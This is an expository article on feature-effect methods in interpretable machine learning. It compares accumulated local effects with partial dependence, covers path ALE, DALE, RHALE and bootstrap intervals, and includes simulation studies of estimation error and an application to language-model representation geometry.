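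Apley and Zhu had already defended the parabola. They doubt that main effects mean much when features are dependent and interact strongly. If main effects are meaningful, they argue, the parabola may be more revealing than a flat line because its slope has the same sign as the typical local effect on each side of zero. But they consider the debate largely academic, since "the lower-order effects should not be interpreted in a vacuum."

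Their advice is sound, but analysts often do not follow it. Grömping notes that main-effect plots are usually the first step of an analysis, so they need to make sense even when features interact. An analyst may look only at a flat line or a parabola before moving on to the next feature.

Formal requirements do not settle the question either. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, list six conditions for splitting a model into main effects and interactions. For example, every effect must average zero, and decomposing an effect a second time must leave it unchanged. ALE meets all six, but the simplest partial dependence decomposition does not, because it subtracts the mean prediction, ρ, from a partial dependence of zero and so gives each feature a constant main effect of −ρ. Iwasawa and Matsumori also prove a theorem that shows how to repair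 such a method. Applied to partial dependence, it gives the properly centred parts described above, with main effects of zero. ALE and the repaired partial dependence decomposition therefore meet the same conditions with different main effects. The sixth condition requires agreement with partial dependence when all features are independent, so the two can differ only when features depend on each other.

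It is better to choose between ALE and partial dependence according to the curve's purpose. At ρ = 0.9, the mean and the two ALE main effects together account for 98 per cent of the variance of x1·x2 over the data, while the partial dependence main effects account for none. ALE is therefore a much better summary of how predictions vary among observations like those in the data. But if an engineer plans to set x1 to 2 on every machine, whatever its x2, the average prediction will be 0, the same as for any other setting of x1, so the flat partial dependence curve is the correct guide. With a fitted model, the accuracy of that curve depends on the model's predictions for combinations of x1 and x2 that the data do not contain.

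Grömping describes a way to remove the correlation by shuffling the values of x1 among the observations. An ALE curve computed from the shuffled data approximates the partial dependence curve. For the product, the parabola becomes a flat line although f has not changed. An ALE curve depends on the data as well as the model, so the same model would have different ALE curves in two populations with different correlations. The partial dependence of the product model on x1 would change only if the mean of x2 changed.

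She concedes that partial dependence plots have a severe extrapolation problem when a flexible model is fitted to correlated features. She proposes a stratified plot, which resembles the grouped plots of Molnar and colleagues but groups the data by the values of one correlated feature. She tried it on a random forest that predicted the fuel economy of 392 cars, whose engine displacement and horsepower had a correlation of 0.90. Among the least powerful fifth of cars, predicted fuel economy fell steeply as displacement increased, while among the most powerful fifth it hardly fell. A single partial dependence or ALE curve would have hidden this difference.

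### The spread behind the average

A partial dependence curve is the average of the same n ICE curves at every value of the feature, so software can draw those curves behind it. This doesn't work for an ALE curve, because each observation contributes only the short piece of its ICE curve that lies in its own bin. ICE curves drawn behind an ALE plot would average to the partial dependence curve instead.

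For f = x1·x2, the local effect of x1 is x2. Among observations with a given x1, these effects have a mean of ρx1, which is the ALE slope, and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), which the ALE curve does not show. The standard deviation is 1 when ρ is 0 and 0.44 when ρ is 0.9. With ρ = 0.9, the slope at x1 = 1.5 is 1.35, and about 95 per cent of local effects lie between 0.5 and 2.2. At x1 = 0, the slope is zero, and about 95 per cent lie between −0.85 and 0.85. The ALE curve is therefore a fair summary of the effects at x1 = 1.5, but at x1 = 0 it hides positive and negative effects that cancel out.

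The local effects have a variance of 1 across all observations. The ALE curve shows a share ρ² of this variance through its changing slope, but does not show the remaining 1 − ρ².

This spread helps detect interactions because, as Heiß et al. show, local effects at a fixed value of the plotted feature can differ only if that feature interacts with others. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* uses the square root of the average variance over the feature's range as a single measure of interaction strength. RHALE adds the spread to the ALE plot.

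SAILS, the method of Heiß et al., is meant to explain the spread. In each bin, it fits an additive model that predicts the local effects from the other features. For the product of independent features, the fitted effect is the same straight line, x2, in every bin, so SAILS treats the interaction as linear in x1 and can show it as a single curve. It measures linearity by how much of the variation one common curve explains across all bins, with 90 per cent as a possible threshold.

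Heiß et al. warn that correlation can make this check fail. For the product, the additive model centres its curve separately in each bin, so the fitted line is x2 − ρx1, which shifts from bin to bin. A single curve for all bins then explains only 1 − ρ² of the variation, or 19 per cent at ρ = 0.9. SAILS would therefore not identify the interaction as linear, even though the model has not changed.

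### Joining local effects into curves

Zhu and Apley's method, path ALE, keeps the individual local effects instead of averaging them within bins. It takes one local effect from each bin, accumulates them into a curve, and repeats this with the remaining effects until none are left. With n observations in K bins of equal size, this produces n/K curves.

The table shows an invented example for f = x1·x2, with six observations and three bins. Each bin is one unit wide, so each observation's local effect equals its value of x2.

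| Bin of x1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower local effect | −1.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Higher local effect | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Average (ALE) | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The ALE curve falls and then rises back to its starting height. If we join the lower effects from each bin into one curve and the higher effects into another, the first ends 1.2 below its start and the second 1.2 above. The ALE curve is their average. Swapping the two effects in the middle bin would leave that average unchanged, but the curves would end at −0.4 and 0.4. The spread of the curves therefore depends partly on the rule for joining them, and no joined curve describes a real observation.

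Zhu and Apley propose two rules. The first quantile path joins the smallest local effect in each bin, the second joins the second smallest, and so on. Connected paths join observations that have similar values of the other features. To find them, the algorithm splits the observations in every bin at the median of one of the other features, using the feature for which the average local effects of the two halves differ most. It splits the halves in the same way until each group has one observation per bin, which forms a path.

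The main-effect importance of a feature is the variance of its ALE curve over the data. Zhu and Apley compute the total-effect importance by shifting the path curves so that they are all zero at the same feature value, then taking the variance over both the data and the curves. They prove that the total effect is never smaller than the main effect, and that the two are equal only when the feature has no interactions.

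For the product, the quantile paths are the curves

½ρx1² + √(1 − ρ²) · q · x1,

where q is a different number for each curve and follows a standard normal distribution. The main-effect importance works out at ρ²/2 and the total-effect importance at 1 − ρ²/2. With ρ = 0 they are 0 and 1, so the comparison exposes the interaction that the flat ALE curve hides. With ρ = 0.9 they are 0.405 and 0.595. As ρ approaches 1, both approach 0.5 and the gap closes, because on the line x2 = x1 the product has the same values as the additive model ½x1² + ½x2².

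### Path ALE on simulated and real data

Quantile paths exaggerate interactions when a model's predictions are jagged, as those of tree ensembles usually are. Random ups and downs make the local effects within a bin differ, and sorting them puts the low effects across bins in one curve and the high effects in another. Much of this noise cancels in connected paths.

Zhu and Apley measured the difference on 10,000 simulated observations with four features between 0 and 1. The response has one term each for X1, X2 and X3, plus a product of X1 and X2, and all four terms have the same variance. X4 has no effect. X2 and X3 have a correlation of 0.9. The table gives the square roots of the importances for a random forest, so its values are in the units of the response.

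| Feature | True main effect | Forest, main effect | True total effect | Forest, quantile paths | Forest, connected paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 1.69 |
| X2 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.63 | 2.14 | 1.65 |
| X3 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| X4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

X3 has no interaction, but the quantile paths make it appear to have a strong one. The connected paths come close to the truth for all four features. For a neural network, whose predictions are smoother, both kinds of path give almost exactly the right totals.

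They compared these results with permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when we shuffle one feature. For the neural network, it correctly ranked X1 and X2 well above X3. For the forest, it ranked X3 (2.01) above X2 (1.87). Both models had a cross-validated R² of about 0.97, so accuracy on ordinary data does not explain the different rankings. Shuffling X2 separately from X3 creates combinations that do not occur, and the forest predicted much less accurately than the network in such regions.

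In a smaller test, Zhu and Apley reused the noisy response X1 + X2² with its two nearly identical features, and fitted neural networks to 100 data sets of 200 observations each. The square roots of the true importances are about 0.29 and 0.30. The ALE main effects averaged 0.288 and 0.307, and the total effects were almost the same, as they should be without an interaction. In the run where the two ALE values differed most, they were 0.20 and 0.38. The worst run for permutation importance produced 0.20 and 0.93.

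The bicycle data contain a real case of effects that cancel. Zhu and Apley fitted a neural network to the logarithm of hourly rentals, using ten features. Whether a day is a working day has a main effect of only 0.09, the fifth largest, but a total effect of 0.56, second only to the hour. Its strongest second-order ALE effect was with the hour. The rush-hour peaks are sharper on working days and disappear on other days. An analyst who picked features by their ALE main effects could easily have overlooked the working-day feature.

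Path ALE needs no more predictions than an ordinary ALE curve. Computing connected paths for the bicycle model took about three seconds per feature on a laptop.

### Interactions among three or more features

Second-order ALE plots cannot show an interaction that involves three features at once. Zhu and Apley suggest checking for these by adding up the mean prediction, all the main effects and all the second-order effects, and comparing the sum, f₂, with the model:

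R² = 1 − Var(f − f₂) / Var(f).

The difference f − f₂ contains all the interactions of third and higher order. For x1·x2, R² is exactly 1. For x1·x2·x3 with independent standard normal features, every main effect and every second-order effect is zero, so R² is 0. If R² is close to 1, an analyst can also measure a feature's total importance without paths, as the variance of the sum of its main effect and all its second-order effects. For x1·x2, this gives 1 − ρ²/2 again.

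Intermediate values are harder to interpret. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* notes that ALE does not provide a variance decomposition, so the variances of the parts need not add up to the model's variance. For x1·x2 at ρ = 0.9, the parts have variances of 0.405, 0.405 and 0.036, which total about 0.85, compared with 1.81 for the model. The rest comes from correlations between the parts.

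For the same reason, R² is not a true share and can even be negative. Take the model

f = (x1·x2 − (x1² + x2²)/3) · x3,

where all three features are standard normal, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.5, and x3 is independent of both. The variance of f is 0.5, but the third-order term has a variance of 0.5625, so R² is −0.125. The lower-order and third-order terms partly cancel here, and the model varies less than its third-order term alone. A value near 1 is still good evidence that higher-order interactions are small over the data, because it means that f₂ almost reproduces the model's predictions there.

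## Simulations with known answers: estimation error in ALE and partial dependence plots

The ALE curves for x1·x2 came from a formula. In practice, an analyst uses limited data both to fit a model and to estimate its curves, so new data would give different curves. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) study how far such curves are from those of the true function. They compare partial dependence with the true function's partial dependence and ALE with its ALE, so their results do not depend on which of the two is the right main effect.

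### Four sources of error

Imagine repeating the whole analysis many times, each time with new data, a new model and a new plot. At any value of the feature, the average squared distance between the estimated and the true curve is

mean squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

- Model bias is the error that the fitted models have in common. A straight line fitted to a parabola has it in every sample.
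- Estimation bias comes from the way the curve is computed. Partial dependence has none on held-out data, meaning observations that the model was not fitted to. ALE has some even then, because its bins have a width and may be empty.
- Model variance is the variation between models fitted to different training samples.
- Estimation variance is the variation between curves for the same model when different observations are used to draw them.

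All four errors matter when studying the process that produced the data, but only the two estimation errors matter when describing a fitted model.

### Why sampling error comes from interactions

A partial dependence curve is the mean of n ICE curves, so its estimation variance at any point is the variance of the curves' heights there, divided by n. If the fitted model has no interactions involving the feature, the ICE curves are identical after centring, so the centred partial dependence curve can vary between samples only when the model has such interactions.

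For the formula x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, where both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each ICE curve for x1 has a slope of 1 + x2, so the slopes have a standard deviation of 1. The slope of the average curve has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.063 for 250 observations and 0.028 for 1,250.

In an ALE curve, each step is an average over the observations in one bin. If σₖ² is the variance of the local effects in bin k, and each of the K bins holds n/K observations, the step has a variance of σₖ²·K/n. The variance of the uncentred curve's height after m bins is therefore about

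(K/n) · (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₘ²).

Without interactions, all the local effects in a bin are equal, so every σₖ² is zero.

Whether more bins make the curve less precise depends on the model, despite the factor K/n. If predictions change smoothly, doubling K doubles both K/n and the number of terms in the sum. It also halves each local effect, which divides its variance by four. These changes cancel, so the variance of the height depends only on n. In a tree, a jump at a threshold keeps its full size however narrow the bin around it is. Doubling K then halves the number of observations that determine the jump's average size, which doubles the variance.

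Heiß and colleagues checked the rates by computing curves directly from true functions, with samples of 10 to 1,000,000 observations. For a feature with an interaction, the partial dependence error fell roughly as 1/n, while the ALE error was closer to K/n in small samples and to 1/n in large ones. For a feature without interactions, partial dependence had almost no error at any sample size. The ALE error dropped sharply to a similar level once n reached K, probably because every bin could then contain an observation.

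### The simulations

The main experiments use three functions:

- x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, with normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2.
- 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5, with independent features between 0 and 1. Friedman introduced this test function in 1991.
- √(x1² + x2² + 2·x1·x2·cos(θ1 − θ2)), a physics formula for the interference of two waves, with independent features.

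Heiß and colleagues added two irrelevant features to each, and noise whose standard deviation was about a fifth of the response's. They fitted two kinds of model, XGBoost (a popular program for boosted trees) and a generalised additive model with extra terms for pairs of features. They tuned one version of each model for accuracy on new data and deliberately made the other overfit.

They drew the curves from samples of 1,250 or 10,000 observations in three ways. The first used all the data for both the model and the plot. The second fitted the model to 80 per cent of the data and drew the plot from the other 20 per cent, the validation set. The third used five-fold cross-validation, with each fifth of the data serving once as the validation set, and averaged the five curves. They repeated every combination 30 times.

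### Training data or held-out data

Some analysts prefer to compute the curves on the training data because the training set is larger, while others worry that an overfitted model will give a misleading curve on data it was fitted to. That worry is justified for permutation importance, which is based on prediction errors, because an overfitted model's errors are too small on its training data.

Heiß and colleagues found that computing effect curves on the training data added hardly any bias. With 10,000 observations of the correlated function, the bias of tuned XGBoost's partial dependence curve for x1 was 0.414 on training data, 0.420 on validation data and 0.422 with cross-validation. One likely reason is that neither ALE nor partial dependence plots use the observed responses. Another is that most predictions behind a partial dependence curve are for feature combinations that were not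 in the training data, even when the values of the other features come from it.

A bias of about 0.4 is large, since the true curve is a straight line with a standard deviation of 1. Extrapolation is the likely cause. The ALE curves of the same models had a bias of about 0.05. On validation data, increasing the sample from 1,250 to 10,000 observations reduced the bias of partial dependence only from 0.54 to 0.42, because even the larger sample contains almost no observations with a high x1 and a low x2.

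The size of the sample used to draw the plot mattered more, especially for ALE. The table gives mean squared errors of the ALE curve for x1 in the correlated function, with 1,250 observations in total.

| Model | Training data | Validation set | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive with pairs, tuned | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
| Additive with pairs, overfitted | 0.0123 | 0.0277 | 0.0178 |
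| XGBoost, tuned | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |

The validation set gave the worst estimates for all three models. It has only 250 observations, and Heiß and colleagues used 100 grid points for every sample size. The resulting 99 bins hold an average of 2.5 observations each, and about eight would typically be empty. Cross-validation also computes each of its five curves from 250 observations. Averaging the curves reduces their variance but not their shared bias, which probably explains why cross-validation did not match the training data here. An analyst with a small validation set could use fewer bins, so the comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of held-out data.

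With 10,000 observations, the differences were much smaller. For the overfitted additive model, the error was 0.0011 on training data, 0.0017 on the validation set and 0.0011 with cross-validation.

### When cross-validation helps

Cross-validation was most useful for overfitted models. The next table splits the variance of the ALE curve for x1 in Friedman's function into model variance and estimation variance, for XGBoost with 1,250 observations. The estimation variance is the total minus the model variance.

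| | Training data | Validation set | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted, model variance | 0.43 | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| Overfitted, estimation variance | 0.60 | 3.14 | 0.57 |
| Overfitted, total | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |
| Tuned, model variance | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Tuned, estimation variance | 0.011 | 0.074 | 0.015 |
| Tuned, total | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |

Averaging five models cancels some of the noise each has fitted, so model variance falls. Estimation variance is about the same as on the training data, because the five folds together contain all 1,250 observations.

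Tuning the model reduced the total variance on training data from 1.02 to 0.034, while cross-validating the overfitted model only reduced it to 0.66. The cross-validated curve also describes an average of five models, so it is less suitable for explaining the one model that an organisation uses.

Overfitting increases estimation variance because it creates accidental interactions. The feature x4 has no interactions in Friedman's function, yet its ALE curve had an estimation variance of 0.70 for the overfitted XGBoost model on training data, compared with 0.0075 for the tuned model.

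The split between the two kinds of variance is only approximate. For the overfitted XGBoost on the wave function, the estimation variance of one ALE curve was 2.36 on the validation set, more than the total variance of 1.91. Heiß and colleagues attribute such results to unstable bin assignments. They tested only two kinds of model and only functions with few features.

### Choosing the number of bins

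These experiments cannot show how many bins are best, because the true and estimated curves use the same bins, which removes the error caused by their width. An invented example shows what is at stake. Let the model be

f = sin(2πx) + x·z,

with 200 observations spread evenly over x between 0 and 1. The feature z is independent of x, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The correct ALE curve is the sine wave. Suppose also that the data contain another feature that differs from x by a scatter with a standard deviation of 0.07, like the nearly identical features in Apley and Zhu's example.

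| Bins | Observations per bin | Largest error from joining the edges with straight lines | Farthest move, in standard deviations of the scatter | Standard error of the slope in a bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.00 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.21 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

With two bins, the edges are at 0, 0.5 and 1, where the sine is zero, so the curve is flat apart from sampling error. Wide bins also move observations up to seven standard deviations away from the line the data lie on.

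With 100 bins, the curve follows the wave closely but is jagged, because each bin's slope has a standard error of 2.1 and the true slope is never steeper than 6.3. The errors largely cancel as they accumulate, so the height at the right-hand end has a standard error of 0.21 for any number of bins. If the interaction were a jump of size z at a single threshold, as in a tree, the last column would give the standard error of the jump in the curve.

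Ten bins are a reasonable compromise here, or somewhat more for a smooth model. In general, the choice depends on how quickly the effect changes and how strongly the feature interacts and correlates with other features. An analyst can compare curves with different numbers of bins. A bump that appears only with narrow bins may be noise, and one that appears only with wide bins may come from extrapolation.

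### Derivatives at the observed points

For differentiable models, *DALE* computes derivatives at the observed points, so it can use wide bins without moving the observations. It averages the derivatives within each bin and multiplies the average by the bin's width. The estimate is unbiased if the prediction is linear in the plotted feature within each bin. Otherwise, wide bins still blur the curve.

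In the main test, all the data lie near the line x2 = x1, and the function changes rapidly away from it. Error is measured as the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true curve, so a flat line at the mean would have an error of 1. Ordinary ALE had an error of 100 with one bin, 0.78 with five and 0.34 with 20. DALE's error was at most 0.1 with few bins. With 50 bins, both methods gave similar, noisy curves, because derivatives do not make up for a lack of observations.

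For the hour of the day in the bicycle data, the same measure gave the following results, with a 200-bin curve as the reference.

| Bins | 100 | 50 | 25 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DALE | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

This is weaker evidence, because the reference is itself an estimate. The hour takes only 24 values, so at least 176 of the 200 equally wide bins contain no data. Most bin edges also fall between whole hours, where the network has no training data. Apley and Zhu's quantile bins avoid this problem because their edges are on whole hours.

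DALE is also faster when there are many features, because a neural network's slopes for all features can be computed in one pass. For all 11 features of the bicycle model, DALE took 1.4 seconds and ALE took 10.9. The slopes do not depend on the bins, so trying another number of bins K takes almost no extra time.

### Bins of variable width

A single bin width may not suit a feature's whole range. *RHALE* gives an example with 60 observations, in which the effect follows part of a sine wave in the left half of the range and is flat in the right half. Five equal bins blur the wave, while 50 make the curve noisy. The paper's method chose six bins for the left half and one for the right.

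RHALE also uses derivatives, and chooses the bin edges by minimising the variance of the slopes within bins, weighted by bin width. Part of this variance is real variation between observations with the same feature value, and its total over the range does not depend on the bins. The rest arises when the average slope changes within a bin, and better edges can reduce it. A discount favours bins with more observations, and a typical setting requires each bin to hold at least a twentieth of the data.

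A RHALE plot shows the standard deviation of the slopes as a band around the average curve. For the first ICE simulation, in which X2 has a slope of −5 or 5 depending on the sign of X3, RHALE put all 100 observations into a single bin. The average slope in that bin has a standard error of 0.5. With 20 bins of five observations each, the standard error in each bin would be 2.2. The curve was almost flat, and the wide band around it revealed the opposing effects.

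For X3, however, both the curve and the band were zero, and *RHALE* concludes that X3 is not related to the output. This is wrong, because the formula jumps by 10·X2 when X3 crosses zero. The derivative with respect to X3 is zero on both sides of the jump and does not capture it. Ordinary ALE compares predictions on the two sides, so the spread of its local effects in the bin containing the jump would reveal the interaction.

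### Corners of a small cube

*Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (Chang and Chang, 2025) proposes A2D2E, a method that does not need derivatives. It places a small cube around each observation, runs the model at the corners and fits a linear regression to the predictions. The regression's coefficient for the plotted feature replaces the derivative. Like DALE, the method then averages these coefficients within each bin, multiplies each average by the bin width and adds up the results.

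The corners are a D-optimal design, meaning they minimize the joint uncertainty about the regression coefficients. With four features, a cube has 16 corners, so each slope is the average of eight differences instead of one. If the model's predictions are jagged and the irregularities at the corners are independent, averaging divides their contribution to the variance by eight. Heiß and colleagues note that Chang and Chang show a reduction in variance and prove that the estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches the correct curve as the data grow.

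The cube's size does not depend on bin width, so wide bins need not cause extrapolation far from the data. But the number of corners doubles with each added feature. For the 11 features of the bicycle data, each hour would require 2,048 predictions, or about 36 million in total, compared with about 383,000 for all 11 curves in ordinary ALE.

### What bootstrap intervals leave out

A bootstrap estimates sampling error by repeating a calculation on samples drawn at random, with replacement, from the data. Okoli's ale package for R can bootstrap ALE curves and draw an interval around their average. If the same model is used for every sample, the interval reflects only estimation variance.

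An interval based on estimation variance alone can be far too narrow. For the tuned XGBoost on Friedman's function, estimation variance was about a third of the total variance of the ALE curve for x1 on training data, so such an interval would be about 57 per cent as wide as one that also covered model variance. For partial dependence on the same feature, it would be only about a fifth as wide.

With a linear regression that has no product terms, the interval around the centred ALE curve would have almost no width, because every observation has the same local effect. The coefficient could still have a large standard error. The package can also refit the model to each bootstrap sample, which includes this uncertainty but takes more computation.

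Neither kind of bootstrap corrects for model bias. With the correlated function and 1,250 observations, tuned XGBoost's partial dependence on x1 had a standard deviation of about 0.11 across repetitions and a bias of about 0.54, so an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the estimate would miss the true curve over much of its range.

### Cross-fitted curves for language models

*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* combines ALE with cross-validation and a bootstrap to study how language models represent text internally. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in space. The local dimensionality of a text is roughly the number of independent directions in which the points around it spread out.

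The study estimated this quantity for 2,000 short English excerpts at an early, a middle and a late layer of the models Pythia, Qwen and Apertus. Random forests then predicted it from 46 features, such as the number of words and the share of nouns. Their R² on held-out excerpts ranged from 0.25 to 0.55 and was highest at the middle layers.

For each model and layer, the researchers drew ALE curves for the five most important features, using local effects from the held-out fifth of the excerpts in each of five folds. They reported the direction of an effect between the 10th and 90th percentiles only if the bootstrap interval excluded zero and the sign agreed in at least four of the five folds.

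The fold requirement is a rough check on model variance, since each fold has its own forest. It would be weak on its own because at least four of five independent random signs would match 37.5 per cent of the time, and forests that share three quarters of their training data are more likely to agree.

Several relationships had the same direction in all three models. Predicted dimensionality rose with excerpt length at the early layers, fell with the share of common nouns and with average word length at the middle layers, and rose with the share of proper nouns at the late layers. At Pythia's middle layer, the estimated dimensionality was 51 for a biochemistry title in which 48 per cent of the words are nouns, and 209 for a chatty comment about fictional creatures.

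The researchers also compared the 150 excerpts with the lowest dimensionality and the 150 with the highest, without using the forests. Most of the differences had the same direction as the ALE effects, so these patterns were not artifacts of the forests. But this comparison cannot separate the features from one another, or from topic and genre. Technical writing tends to have both more nouns and longer words, and the ALE curves divide the effect between these two features only as well as the forests do.
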